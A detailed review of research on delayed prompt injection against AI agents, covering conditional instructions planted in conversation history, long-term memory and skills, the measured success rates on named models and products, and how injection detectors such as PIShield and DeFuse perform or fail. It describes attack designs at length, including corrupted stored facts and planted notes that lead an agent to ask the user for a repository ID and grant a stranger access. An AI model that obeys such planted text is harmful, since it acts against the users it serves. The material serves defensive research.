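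These intervals account only for random variation in sampling attacks like the ones in the trial. The researchers do not explain how they selected the 30 attacks. Attacks also succeeded more often on the products than on any bare model in the paired test, where the highest success rate was 34.2%. Better wording, the different models, or coding agents' freedom to run commands could explain this difference.

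The 50% figure for Google Assistant may come from a different procedure than the results for the eight coding agents, so it is safer to draw conclusions from the coding agents alone. The outcomes listed for Google Assistant include manipulating home devices, deleting calendar events and streaming the user's video, which the procedure with a code repository and a receiving server doesn't explain. Nassi, a co-author, had already demonstrated similar attacks on Google's assistants through calendar invitations.

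Szczepaniak and colleagues say the products blocked the immediate attacks, but they observed only that the data did not arrive. A filter might have removed the instruction, the model might have refused it, or the agent might have ignored the file. The trials therefore don't show which safeguard the delayed version got past.

### How strong the immediate attacks were

The size of the gap depends on how strong the immediate attacks were. Szczepaniak and colleagues call their immediate attacks a naive baseline and acknowledge that stronger attacks, or attacks adapted to the target, could narrow the gap.

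The gap between immediate and delayed injections was much smaller in the paper's SecAlign test. Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B obeyed 18.7% of immediate injections and 27.5% of delayed ones, a ratio of about 1.5. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-70B, an earlier release of the same size, obeyed 0.1% and 26.1%. The two tests used different models, different sets of pairs and somewhat different set-ups, and the paper doesn't isolate which of these mattered. Still, the immediate rate seems to vary more with these conditions than the delayed rate does. Delaying an injection turns near-total refusal into frequent obedience in some set-ups, but not in all of them.

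Other researchers' results support this. *INFUSE* (2026), a general benchmark of indirect prompt injection, reports success rates of 41.9% on a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.4% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Szczepaniak and colleagues ran Gemini CLI and Claude Code with the same two models, apart from the preview label. Their immediate attacks had success rates of only 3% and 0%, while their delayed attacks reached 83% and 50%, higher than the INFUSE figures for both models. The comparison is rough because INFUSE used different agent software and tasks, and because its figures come from a language model judge, which on average found more successes than a rule-based check did. Even so, a stronger baseline would probably have narrowed the gap between immediate and delayed attacks in the product trials without closing it.

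An attack success rate of zero can also mean that the agent hesitated over an incomplete request, rather than that it recognised the attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in AgentDojo and at first recorded no successful attacks. In the transcripts, the agent often put off financial actions when the request lacked details, whoever had made it. For the main experiments, the researchers changed the system prompt to tell the agent that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. Some of the zeros in the product trials may have the same cause, in which case the agent might obey a more complete version of the attack.

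### Newer models, longer conversations and outside checks

Most of the models in the paired test were old by the time of the experiment. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. The researchers ran the four open models at reduced numerical precision to save memory and used Grok-4.20 with reasoning off. The products were current, but many ran small or fast models, such as a mini model in Codex at a low reasoning setting. None of these results shows how a vendor's strongest model would behave with time to reason about a planted condition.

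The nearest independent evidence on a newer model comes from Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*. They used a language model to rewrite 40 attacks from AgentDojo's office suite, all of which had failed against GPT-5.6-Luna. Each rewritten attack stated a condition, stayed on the subject of the user's request, and changed the content of an action the user had asked for instead of adding a new one. Seven of the 40 (17.5%) then succeeded, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 32%. The success rate against Meta-SecAlign-70B also rose from 0% to 17.5%.

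The study by Chang and colleagues is not a replication, and because it made three changes at once, it can't isolate the condition's contribution. They chose GPT-5.6-Luna partly because it had scored zero on the original attacks, which made a rise in successful attacks more likely. Their definition of a conditional injection also includes conditions that are already true when the agent reads the text, so some of the successes may have involved no delay. In any such cases, SecAlign failed on text that was still in the untrusted slot, and the move into conversation history can't explain the failure. The study does show that a zero on standard attacks is weak evidence of safety, even for a recent model.

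Outside testing of new models has not filled the gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an evaluation by the security company Gray Swan, which used an automated attacker on 85 recorded sessions with coding and personal agents. Every attack had an objective the agent could complete in one turn, so the evaluation did not test injections that wait for the user's next message. Similarly, Chang and colleagues examined nine research benchmarks and found conditional attacks mainly in the ones built to study them.

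Another limitation of the paired test is that the cue always came in the very next message. In ordinary use, it might come twenty messages later or not at all, and by then the software may have shortened or summarised the conversation and lost the planted text. The reported success rates therefore apply only when the user supplies the cue promptly. If only half of users did so while the text was still in the conversation, Grok-4.20's 34.2% would fall to about 17%. Longer conversations don't necessarily favour the defender, though, because a common remark could recur and give the attack several chances. Szczepaniak and colleagues leave the effect of conversation length to future work.

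The paper also contains no vendor's account of what failed and no test of a fix, because the researchers were still notifying the affected companies when they released it. As of November 2026, it appears that no vendor has replied publicly and no outside team has repeated the experiment. The researchers are withholding the attack data until every vendor has had time to respond, and they plan to share it only with vetted researchers on request. Because AgentDojo is public, an outside team could build its own pairs in the meantime and add the stronger immediate attacks and the unrelated second message that the original design lacks.

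## Controlled experiments across sessions

In the paired test, the cue came in the next message, while the attacker's text was still in the conversation. An agent with long-term memory can keep the text after the conversation is gone. Attacks that rely on this have more steps, because the agent must store the text, retrieve it during a later request, and then act on it. The better experiments measure each step separately.

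### How planted text outlives a request

Conversation history, long-term memory and saved skills each preserve planted text differently. In the history, or session context, the text stays word for word until the session ends or the software shortens the history. Long-term memory outlasts the session, but the agent has to save the text and a later search has to find it. Text absorbed into a skill returns as guidance whenever the agent does a task the skill covers.

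*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four routes by which outside text gets into memory or skills. The agent may obey an explicit instruction to save something. It may save the text under a system prompt instruction to keep anything useful. The software may summarize a long conversation into memory, as in Unit 42's attack on a travel chatbot. Or the agent may turn a finished task into a skill, including any step the attacker inserted. The last three routes can work even if the attacker's text contains no command. Skills are riskier in agents that revise their own procedures, because a harmful step that runs without an error counts as a success and later revisions build on it.

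Early attacks on agent memory assumed more access than an email or web page gives. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker who could insert records into the agent's memory or knowledge base, knew the internals of the model used to search it, and could count on a chosen phrase appearing in the user's request. Under those conditions, the agent retrieved the planted records 82% of the time and completed the attack 63% of the time. MINJA (Dong and colleagues, 2025) did not require write access. Its attacker planted records by sending the agent ordinary queries, according to *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025). The attacker in *MemoryGraft* only supplied a document, such as a project's README file, but the attack required the agent to run code in the document that built the poisoned memory. The agent later imitated the unsafe procedures in that memory because they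 looked like its own past successes.

### The Sleeper Attack benchmark

The broadest comparison of these three kinds of state is the Sleeper Attack benchmark, which Li and colleagues released in May 2026 and have since revised. Each of its 474 base cases runs once as a direct attack within a single request and three times as a delayed attack, through session context, memory and skills, for 1,896 instances in total. In the delayed forms, the cue is a harmless second request. A language model simulates the outputs of 330 tools, so the researchers could test unauthorised payments and account takeovers without carrying any out.

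The attacks use three strategies:

- A dormant instruction tells the agent to do something harmful during a later request.
- An eliciting instruction does the same but lacks details that the attacker doesn't know, so the agent must first get them from the user.
- A corrupted fact replaces a saved value, such as a product number, with one the attacker has chosen.

The table gives the attack success rate for each strategy, averaged over seven models.

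| Strategy | Direct attack | Session context | Memory | Skills | Mean of the three delayed forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% | 32.9% |
| Eliciting instruction | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% | 32.1% |
| Corrupted fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% | 56.1% |

Li and colleagues give 45.6% as the average for corrupted facts, but that figure includes the direct attack. The delayed forms alone average 56.1%.

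Injected instructions worked best through skills, and corrupted facts worked best in session context, partly because session context has no write step that can fail. In memory and skills, the agent stored the corrupted fact in 68.0% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 73.2% of those, close to the 68.9% success rate for session context. Instructions more often failed after the agent had stored them. Of the dormant-instruction runs that targeted memory, 84.1% included a write to memory, but only 32.4% ended in the harmful act.

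As in the paired test, a model's resistance to direct attacks was a poor predictor of its resistance to delayed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 6.2% of the direct instructions and 92.6% of those planted in skills. GPT-5.4 obeyed none of the dormant instructions left in session context, but about 35% of those in memory and in skills. Testing GPT-5.4 only within one conversation would have missed this vulnerability.

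A low attack success rate can also mean that a model is bad at using its memory. In a separate test of four sizes of Qwen3, the smallest acted on 88.0% of corrupted facts in session context but only 1.3% of those in memory. Li and colleagues suspect that small models don't update and retrieve memories reliably enough for the attack to work. If so, replacing such a model with a more capable one could make the agent less safe. The largest of the four had the highest attack success rate under all three strategies.

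### Asking the user, and using the wrong value

The eliciting instruction almost never worked within a single request, but once the agent had stored it, it worked about as well as the dormant instruction. In one simulated case, the attacker planted a note in a skill for finding locations. When the user asked for nearby coffee shops, Qwen3.5-Plus first asked for the ID of a private code repository and a collaborator's name. It then gave the collaborator access to the repository and listed the coffee shops. Agents obtained every detail they needed in 50.9% of the delayed runs, and 62.4% of those runs ended in a successful attack.

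In these runs, a second language model instructed to be generally cooperative played the user. An attentive person might question what a repository has to do with coffee, so the rates would probably be lower with such a user. Still, as in SafeBreach's attack on Gemini, a user's answer to a question is weak evidence that they consent to what the agent does next.

Corrupted facts are hard to catch because the agent uses the tool the user asked for, with a wrong argument. In the product-deletion case, a rule limiting which tools the agent may use for the request would allow the deletion call. A monitor that compared the call with the request would find that they matched, because the user had referred to the saved product without giving its number. To catch the error, the system would need a record of where the number came from or a trustworthy copy to compare it with. Qwen3.5-Flash, the model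 in this case, asked for confirmation in the direct version of the attack but went ahead in the delayed version.

The design of these cases also raises the success rate. The researchers left one value out of each second request, so the agent had to look it up. The 56.1% therefore applies to requests that depend on the poisoned value, which many real requests would not use.

### Simulated tools and fixed wording

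The agent's instructions limit how far the benchmark's rates apply to real products. When memory is available, the agent has instructions to review all of its memories at the start of each new request. When skills are available, it has instructions to read the relevant ones before using a tool. The agent therefore retrieves planted text far more reliably than it would in a product that searches memory only when a request seems to need it.

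The researchers also used one fixed wording for each combination of strategy and state. They refined it on a handful of cases outside the benchmark, using a model that was not among the seven. An attacker who adjusted the wording to the target might do much better. In a smaller test on two Qwen models, Li and colleagues kept the planted instruction and the user's task the same and changed only the kind of cue. Success in session context rose from 12.0% to between 64% and 88%. The direct attacks also have their own fixed wording, so part of the gap between direct and delayed attacks may come from phrasing. The paired test by Szczepaniak and colleagues is better evidence on that narrower question.

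The scoring has some errors. Two annotators independently reviewed the success rules for 100 cases and agreed on 97, which Li and colleagues report as a sign of quality. But each annotator judged about a tenth of the rules to be incorrect. These errors could make the success rates too high or too low.

To see whether the attacks depended on simulation, Li and colleagues repeated some of them in OpenCode, a real coding agent with its own agent prompt. The agent retrieved live web pages, edited files, queried databases and sent data to a test server, all in isolated workspaces with made-up records. Attacks succeeded in 40.0% of 150 tasks on Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% on DeepSeek-V3.2. Dormant instructions worked more often on Qwen3.5-Plus (46.0%, versus 18.0% on DeepSeek-V3.2), while corrupted facts worked more often on DeepSeek-V3.2 (74.0%, versus 60.0% on Qwen3.5-Plus). The attacks therefore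 don't require the simulated tools or the benchmark's agent prompt, though the user was still simulated and the payloads were still fixed.

### How long planted content lasts

Li and colleagues tested persistence by putting harmless requests between the planting and the cue, up to a total of 20 interactions. They ran this test only with corrupted facts on Qwen3.5-Plus. The attack's success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% in session context, presumably because newer messages competed with the planted value. It fell from 68.5% to 63.1% in skills and from 49.3% to 42.7% in memory. With about 150 cases at each distance, the drops for skills and memory could be due to chance, but the drop for session context is too large for chance to explain.

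An attack that fails at the first cue can succeed at a second. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.5-Flash by giving a second cue, in a fresh session, in each case where the agent had stored the text but not carried out the attack. For dormant instructions in Qwen3.5-Plus's memory, cumulative success rose from 41.0% to 85.6% of successful writes, or from about 35% to 73% of all attempts. For corrupted facts in the same model's memory, it rose from 60.7% to 94.3% of successful writes. The second cue added almost nothing for dormant instructions in skills, where success rose from 27.2% to 28.6%.

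Li and colleagues didn't give a second cue in the original session for comparison, so the improvement could come from the fresh session or from another chance. Either way, a user can't remove the danger by starting a new conversation. An operator who sees a failed attack should also check what the agent saved.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied injections over longer periods, planting text in a single tool result and following the agent through sequences of up to 60 sessions. They compared five memory systems, mainly with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent's model. Their injections can take effect immediately as well as later, so they are not strictly delayed injections, but the later sessions show what can persist through memory alone.

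The results varied widely by memory system. On four of the five systems, some form of the planted text reached memory in at least 97% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, extracts facts from a session instead of keeping the full record, and some form of the text reached its memory in 61% of runs. When the sessions all involved one kind of work, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the system. After an automated search for more effective wording, the range was 9% to 46%.

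In longer sequences that mixed four kinds of work, attacks on four of the systems succeeded less often as more sessions passed after planting. On Letta, the success rate stayed at about 15% even after more than 30 sessions, probably because Letta supplies part of its memory to the model in every session.

Those agents began with an empty memory. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation, success fell to between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks. The planted text still reached memory about as often as before, but there was now much more material that could be retrieved instead. Letta had been one of the most vulnerable systems, but with the preloaded conversations, no attacks on it succeeded. Tests that start with an empty memory therefore probably overstate the risk to an assistant someone has used for months. Some risk remains, though, as 45% of the runs with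 Memora, another of the systems, still had at least one successful attack in a later session.

Planted text can also spread when an agent acts on a poisoned memory and its saved record of the action includes the attacker's instruction. In the single-domain runs with the original wording, 18% to 40% of the later tasks that retrieved poisoned material got at least some of it from entries the system had created or altered after the planting session. A defender who deleted only the original record would have missed those entries.

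### From storage to action

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models against text hidden in a document and meant to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a brand or a standing wish to have files sent somewhere. The study measured the writing, retrieval and use of these memories separately. Some of its 700 test cases were designed to change what the assistant says in conversation, and others to change what an agent does with its tools.

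Most models readily saved the false memories when they controlled their own memory. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of those aimed at conversation and 91.5% of those aimed at actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively, and often refused explicitly. These rates depend partly on the surrounding software. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories in set-ups modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, which presented documents and memory tools differently.

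Whether a saved memory was retrieved depended on the later request. When a separate model chose which memories to retrieve, it returned the false one in 90% to 98% of sessions on a related topic and 3% to 18% of sessions on an unrelated one. Once in the prompt of a related session, the false memory influenced 42% to 85% of conversations and 60% to 89% of agent tasks. End to end, attacks on related topics succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversation cases and 3.0% to 66.0% of action cases. The success rate for unrelated topics never exceeded 5%.

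The 3.0% figure is almost certainly Claude Sonnet 4.6's, and it results from the model rarely saving the memories. In related agent tasks, the model still acted on 60% of the false memories that reached its prompt. It is mainly protected when memories are saved, so text that enters memory some other way could do much more damage.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on live web assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked, so the results show that these attacks also work on products, but not how often a new attack would.

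*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* varies the agent software instead of the model. Its benchmark has 3,240 attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. It defines attack success as the share of attempts that put the attacker's instruction into memory, which corresponds to the write rate in the other two studies. This rate was 34.25% on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES. In a follow-up session on a related subject, the stored text influenced the agent in 17.40% of successful writes on OpenClaw and 64.70% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results gives a rate for both steps together of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES.

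The model was the same, so the software accounts for this difference. HERMES saves memories more freely and copies them into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves them only when the agent decides to search. HERMES's approach is useful in ordinary work because the agent doesn't have to remember to search, but it also removes a step at which an attack could fail.

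The same study compares a plain command to save something with a conditional one that waits for an ordinary reply from the user. On OpenClaw, the conditional form got the attacker's text into memory in 67.89% of attempts, against 18.25% for the plain command. This agrees with the paired test within one conversation. But the text stored through the conditional form had less influence in the later session, so the two forms succeeded almost equally often over the whole chain, at about 9% and 8%. On HERMES, the conditional form kept its advantage, at about 71% to 37%.

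### Where the studies seem to disagree

Corrupted facts were the most successful strategy in the Sleeper Attack benchmark, but OpenClaw saved only 8.33% of the false facts it encountered in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. Li and colleagues' injections in the benchmark steer the agent into changing a saved value that the user's next request depends on. In the other study, the false fact comes with no command, and the agent has to decide whether it is worth saving. A plausible falsehood is hard for a filter to detect, but the agent may not save it either. HERMES, which has a looser policy on what to save, stored 64.50% of such facts.

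Results also differed for requests unrelated to the planted memory. Pulipaka and colleagues found that such requests almost never activated it, but in the Sleeper Attack benchmark, a search for a coffee shop was enough. Agents in that benchmark read their memories or skills whatever the user asked, and the planted text was an instruction. Pulipaka and colleagues planted statements about the user, which a model can reasonably ignore when they are irrelevant to the task. Defenders can't assume that a memory is harmless because it seems irrelevant to most requests, but retrieving only relevant memories should stop many attacks.

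### Defences at reading and at writing

Li and colleagues tested three defences on four of the models in their study, with 450 instances per model. One adds rules to the agent's prompt, such as treating the current request as the main authority on what to do. Another uses LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, to check what each tool returns and attach a warning to anything it classifies as unsafe. The most extensive uses a different guard model, AgentDoG, to check tool returns and block unsafe writes to memory and skills.

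| Defence | Attack success rate, four models |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8% |
| Rules in the prompt | 21.4% |
| Guard on tool returns | 19.8% |
| Guard on tool returns and on writes | 16.4% |

About half of the attacks that worked on undefended agents still worked against the best defence. The final drop in attack success, from 19.8% to 16.4%, isn't clear evidence that checking writes helps, because the guard model changed at the same time. A third of the instances also used session context, where there is no write to check. On Qwen3.5-Flash, the guard on tool returns did slightly better than the more extensive defence. The reported results cover only attack success, so they don't show how much ordinary work the guards blocked. The attacks were also not adapted to the defences.

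Instructions that tell a model what not to remember gave mixed results in *Hidden in Memory*. With a simple warning in its system prompt, GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8% of the false memories aimed at conversation. A version refined by automated search cut this to 0.0%, and the assistants still saved memories when users directly asked them to. On Kimi K2.6, the refined version cut the share saved from 95.0% to 6.2%, but it rose to 64.6% when the researchers generated a new attack with access to the defended prompt.

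Screening at first reading was least effective against attacks that looked like ordinary information. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* tested four existing prompt injection defences on its attacks. The best, PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as the detector, flagged 67.67% of the attacks and 1.00% of harmless items. Its recall was 84.44% on attacks with a recognisable pattern, such as a command or a stated condition, but 42.50% on those that resembled legitimate facts, past experience or normal working steps. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning lowered its overall recall to 61.60%.

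## Tests of detectors on delayed injections

PromptArmor runs a large language model on every item it screens, which is slow and expensive for an agent that reads a lot of mail and web pages. Smaller detectors cost much less. In the same paper as their paired test, Szczepaniak and colleagues tested three of these smaller detectors on delayed injections, then retrained them on examples of the attack and built a fourth, DeFuse, specifically to detect it.

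### How the detectors work

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (279 million parameters) and PIGuard (184 million) are text classifiers, small language models trained on labelled examples to score how likely a piece of text is to be an injection. PIGuard's developers also tried to stop it from flagging harmless text containing words common in attacks. Both models score the text without the user's request or any information about the agent that will read it.

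PIShield uses a language model's internal activations. A language model passes each token (a word or part of a word) through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token. PIShield runs the document through Llama-3.1-8B and takes the 4,096 numbers that layer 13 of 32 produces for the last token. By then the model has processed the whole document, so these numbers can reflect an instruction anywhere in it. PIShield combines them into a weighted sum and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

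z = w(1)x(1) + … + w(4096)x(4096) + b, and score = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training sets only the weights w and the constant b, leaving the language model unchanged. This kind of detector is called a probe.

DeFuse cuts a document into overlapping windows of 15 words, each starting five words after the previous one. FastText, an older and very fast method of representing words, converts each window into 384 numbers, and a linear classifier scores them. The document's score is the highest score of any window. A 20-word injection makes up 1% of a 2,000-word document, so it may barely change the score if a classifier reads the whole document at once, but it fills at least one window. The window scores also show the operator where the suspicious text is.

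The researchers trained DeFuse on 7,844 samples, half of them artificial delayed injections and half ordinary emails from the Enron archive. They tried 20 combinations of text encoder and classifier, and the encoders that needed more compute did no better than FastText. DeFuse took about 1 millisecond per document on a laptop, compared with 31 for Prompt Guard 2, 43 for PIGuard and 139 for PIShield. PIShield would need less than 1 millisecond if the agent already ran on the model that PIShield's probe reads, but the agent in this test used a different model.

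### Released detectors on documents and on live traffic

Szczepaniak and colleagues tested each detector in two ways. The static test used 3,998 harmless documents and 1,870 with a delayed injection in the middle. For the live test, they recorded what an undefended Llama-3.3-70B agent read from its tools in AgentDojo, then ran the detectors on the recordings. They counted an attack as blocked if the detector flagged any tool result in the episode. In both tests, they aimed for a 1% false-positive rate.

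Without a detector, 34.3% of the delayed attacks succeeded. That is higher than the 27.5% for the same model in the SecAlign test because the researchers excluded episodes that exceeded the model's length limit.

| Detector, as released | AUC, static | Recall, static | Recall, live tool results | Attack success, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 34.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.95 | 52.7% | 17.6% | 22.7% |
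| PIGuard | 0.89 | 40.5% | 1.2% | 31.7% |
| PIShield | 0.74 | 13.4% | 56.6% | 9.7% |

PIShield was the worst detector on static documents but by far the best on live traffic, even though its live threshold was stricter than the others', flagging only 0.45% of harmless tool results. PIGuard caught two-fifths of the injections in the static test but almost none in the live one.

The static documents are short, and many come from collections of chat instructions, while the live tool results are mostly structured data and about twice as long. Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute the reversal to this change of input, and a breakdown of PIShield's errors suggests how it happened. At its default threshold, the released probe flagged 98% of harmless documents from one collection of instructions and none from Wikipedia. It seems to detect any instructions, whoever wrote them. To keep false alarms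 at 1% on a test set full of harmless instructions, the threshold has to be so high that most attacks pass. Live tool results such as bank statements and hotel lists contain few instructions, so the threshold can be much lower there.

If this explanation is right, PIShield would do worse for an agent that reads project documentation, recipes or emails full of requests, because those contain many harmless instructions. No similar explanation accounts for the collapse in PIGuard's performance on live traffic. An operator choosing a detector from a published ranking needs to check that the test documents resemble what the agent will read.

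The paper reports the live results inconsistently. In one passage, the three released detectors catch at most 18.8% of malicious tool results at a 1% false-positive rate, but in the detailed results PIShield has a recall of 56.6%. The lower figure would be roughly right for the two text classifiers alone, and may be left over from an earlier draft. The higher figure fits better with PIShield's prevention of 72% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which would be hard if it missed four-fifths of the malicious tool results.

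The live test also doesn't measure how much the detectors would disrupt ordinary work. The researchers ran the detectors on recordings, so they could calculate which attacks a block would have stopped, but not whether the agent could still have finished its user's task. If an episode contained an attack, even a false alarm on a harmless tool result counts in the detector's favour.

Prompt Guard 2 ranked the static documents well, but at its default threshold it flagged only 16.5% of the delayed injections. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them all would also flag 46% of harmless documents. Catching them all with PIGuard or PIShield would flag 92% or 97% of harmless documents, respectively.

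### Whether conditional wording hides an attack

In the static test by Szczepaniak and colleagues, three classifiers flagged delayed injections at least as often as immediate ones. At its default threshold, the released PIGuard flagged 47.1% of the delayed injections and 24.0% of the matching immediate ones. PIShield flagged 77.9% of both. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 16.5% of delayed injections and 13.6% of all injections, which implies a rate of around 11% for immediate ones, though the paper's appendix doesn't list that rate separately. These results, all from the appendix, give reason to doubt the paper's argument that delayed injections get past classifiers because the classifiers' training data contained commands and no conditionals.

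All three detectors were poor at recognising both delayed injections and the same attacks phrased as commands, and none did worse on the delayed form. The immediate injections in this set are plain requests without the stock phrases that real attacks often contain, so the detectors might do better on cruder attacks. But the result contradicts the paper's claim that the delayed form raises the bypass rate at every layer of defence. In these experiments, delay helped the attacks because of how the agent's model responded, and the conditional wording did little or nothing to get them past the classifiers.

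### Retraining on delayed injections

The researchers then retrained each detector on a mixture of delayed injections, immediate injections and harmless documents. They also trained SecAlign further on two-turn conversations in which the preferred response ignored the planted instruction when the cue arrived.

| Defence, retrained | Recall, static, at 1% false positives | Delayed attack success, live |
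|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 87.8% | 7.5% |
| PIGuard | 89.5% | 8.1% |
| PIShield | 99.2% | 29.2% |
| DeFuse, strict threshold | 99.6% | 25.8% |
| DeFuse, 5% false positives | – | 3.0% |
| SecAlign | – | 9.6% |

Retraining greatly improved the text classifiers. Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard each cut live attack success by more than three-quarters, and their results differed by only about ten episodes in 1,556. Their design therefore didn't prevent them from detecting the attack. But the released PIShield had already reached 9.7% attack success without being trained on the new data, so retraining isn't the only way to get a useful detector.

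PIShield's result after retraining is misleading because the researchers trained the new probe on the first 256 tokens of each document, then applied it to texts of up to 4,096 tokens. The probe reads the last token, which was in a different kind of position from the one used in training. The researchers trust the released version's figure of 9.7% instead.

DeFuse gave 4.5% of harmless tool results nearly the maximum score, 0.9999 or more. So many of these scores were tied that no threshold could flag exactly 1% of harmless results. The threshold the researchers used flagged only 0.10%, which let 25.8% of the attacks succeed. At a 5% false-positive rate, the threshold fell below the tied scores, and attack success dropped to 3.0%.

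The paper presents this 3.0% as better than the retrained classifiers' 7.5% and 8.1%, but the comparison is unfair because DeFuse was allowed a false alarm rate five times as high. There are no figures for Prompt Guard 2 or PIGuard at a 5% false alarm rate. That rate is also high for an agent that makes many tool calls. If false alarms were independent, an agent reading 20 harmless tool results would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^20).

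DeFuse's static results are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers say in the main text that they ran all the detectors on a shared set of test documents, but in the appendix they say that they never evaluated DeFuse on that set and warn against a direct comparison. The appendix may describe an earlier stage of the work. Until the researchers clear this up, DeFuse's lead on static documents is best treated as provisional.

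Further training had little effect on SecAlign. The success rate of attacks against it fell from 11.8% to 9.6% after 50 training steps, then rose to 10.4% after 150. This is disappointing because the researchers trained it on the situation in which it had failed, but they used only 1,200 examples, and a larger set might work better.

#### What the retrained detectors learned

All these gains are on attacks that resemble the training examples. Szczepaniak and colleagues removed 6.6% of the delayed test documents because their attack sentences also appeared in the training data. They couldn't do the same for immediate injections, because the generator had produced only 927 distinct sentences for 2,002 test documents and all of them were in the training data. The main comparison therefore leaves out static detection results for immediate injections after retraining. The appendix gives some,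 including a recall of 94.3% for PIGuard, but a detector could reach such figures by memorising the sentences. Szczepaniak and colleagues say the live results are unaffected because the live test uses different documents. But the attack sentences in those documents apparently came from the same generator, so the detectors may have seen some of them in training.

Training also led the text classifiers to flag harmless Wikipedia text as injections. PIGuard flagged 39% of it. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none after one pass through the training data but 47% after three, while its false-positive rate on every other collection stayed at or below 3%. Its overall score improved slightly between the first pass and the third, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the version that wrongly flagged Wikipedia text.

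The researchers blame the flexibility of full retraining, which can adjust hundreds of millions of parameters. They do so because the retrained PIShield adjusted only 4,097 and flagged 0.3% of the same text. Truncation could also have contributed. The classifiers read only the first 256 tokens, so in a long article they might never have reached the injection in the middle. They would then have seen apparently identical text labelled harmful in some cases and harmless in others. However, PIShield was retrained with the same cut-off and did not develop this fault, which counts against truncation as an explanation.

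### Combining detection with a trained model

The retrained classifiers did slightly better than the retrained SecAlign on delayed attacks but worse on immediate ones. In the live test, even the released SecAlign stopped every immediate attack, whereas 12.9% still succeeded against Prompt Guard 2 and 8.0% against PIGuard.

Szczepaniak and colleagues trace both weaknesses to the attack's condition about the future. The condition makes the instruction unlike the commands that SecAlign trains a model to ignore, and it also makes the sentence longer and more distinctive, which helps a classifier find it. They conclude that a developer should use both the trained model, to deal with immediate attacks, and the detector, to remove most delayed ones before the model reads them.

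The argument is reasonable, but the detectors' results show the contrast less clearly. PIGuard let through about the same share of both kinds of attack (8.0% and 8.1%). The detectors look weak on immediate attacks mainly in comparison with SecAlign, whose rate is zero.

The comparison doesn't include a run with both defences in place. The retrained Prompt Guard 2 let through 22% of the delayed attacks that would have succeeded on the undefended agent. If the two defences failed independently, the combined attack success rate would be about 2.6%, which is 22% of SecAlign's 11.8%. But an attack subtle enough to pass the classifier may also be more likely to work on the model, in which case the combined rate would be higher.

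### Why long documents cause false alarms

DeFuse flags a document if any one of its windows scores above the threshold, so its false-positive rate grows with the length of the document. Let p be the chance that the detector wrongly flags a harmless window and N the number of windows. If errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless document is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A document of 2,000 words has about 400 windows. With a 1% error rate per window and the paper's count of 402, the result is 1 − 0.99^402, or about 98%. Nearly every harmless document of that length would be flagged by a detector that is right about 99% of harmless windows. To hold the rate for whole documents at 5%, the operator has to solve the formula for p:

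p = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/402) ≈ 0.00013

The detector could then make an error on only 0.013% of windows, about one in 7,800.

Errors in neighbouring windows can't be fully independent, since the windows share ten of their 15 words, but the formula fits the measurements well. At its default threshold, DeFuse flagged 31% of harmless 100-word documents, 86% of 500-word documents and 98% of 1,000-word documents. Each of these figures implies an error rate of about 2% per window. At 2,000 words it flagged every harmless document because the threshold was in the wrong place, although its scores still separated attacks from harmless text almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998.

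False positives also rose with document length when the researchers set a threshold on Enron emails and applied it to other collections. With every document cut to 100 words, the threshold worked well on all of them, with false-positive rates between 3.6% and 8.5%. At full length, the rate was 17.7% on ordinary web pages, 46.0% on Wikipedia and 83.9% on US government reports, which had a median length of 6,690 words. Recall was at least 99.9% on all of them, but that means little when the detector also flags most of the harmless documents.

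Szczepaniak and colleagues recommend setting the threshold according to document length. In their tests, this would reduce recall only slightly. Even at 2,000 words, DeFuse caught 96.8% of the injections with a threshold that flagged no harmless documents. However, those injections used wording the detector had been trained on. A 2,000-word document needs a per-window error rate about 22 times lower than a 100-word document does, and an attack with less familiar wording may not score high enough to be flagged at such a strict threshold. An attacker who controls the document can also make it longer, which would raise the threshold further.

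Because DeFuse identifies the suspicious window, a system could remove only that passage and let the agent read the rest. Long documents would lose a few harmless sentences instead of being rejected. The paper doesn't test this option, which would work poorly for documents in which every sentence matters, such as contracts.

### New wording

To test DeFuse on unfamiliar wording, the researchers split each component of their generator, such as sentence patterns, cues and the phrasing of attack goals. They trained DeFuse on 70% of each component and tested it on attacks built from the other 30%, repeating this with ten different splits. When injections were placed in 100-word documents, DeFuse caught 88.0% of them, with a false-positive rate of 4.7%. It had caught every injection in the comparable test with familiar wording.

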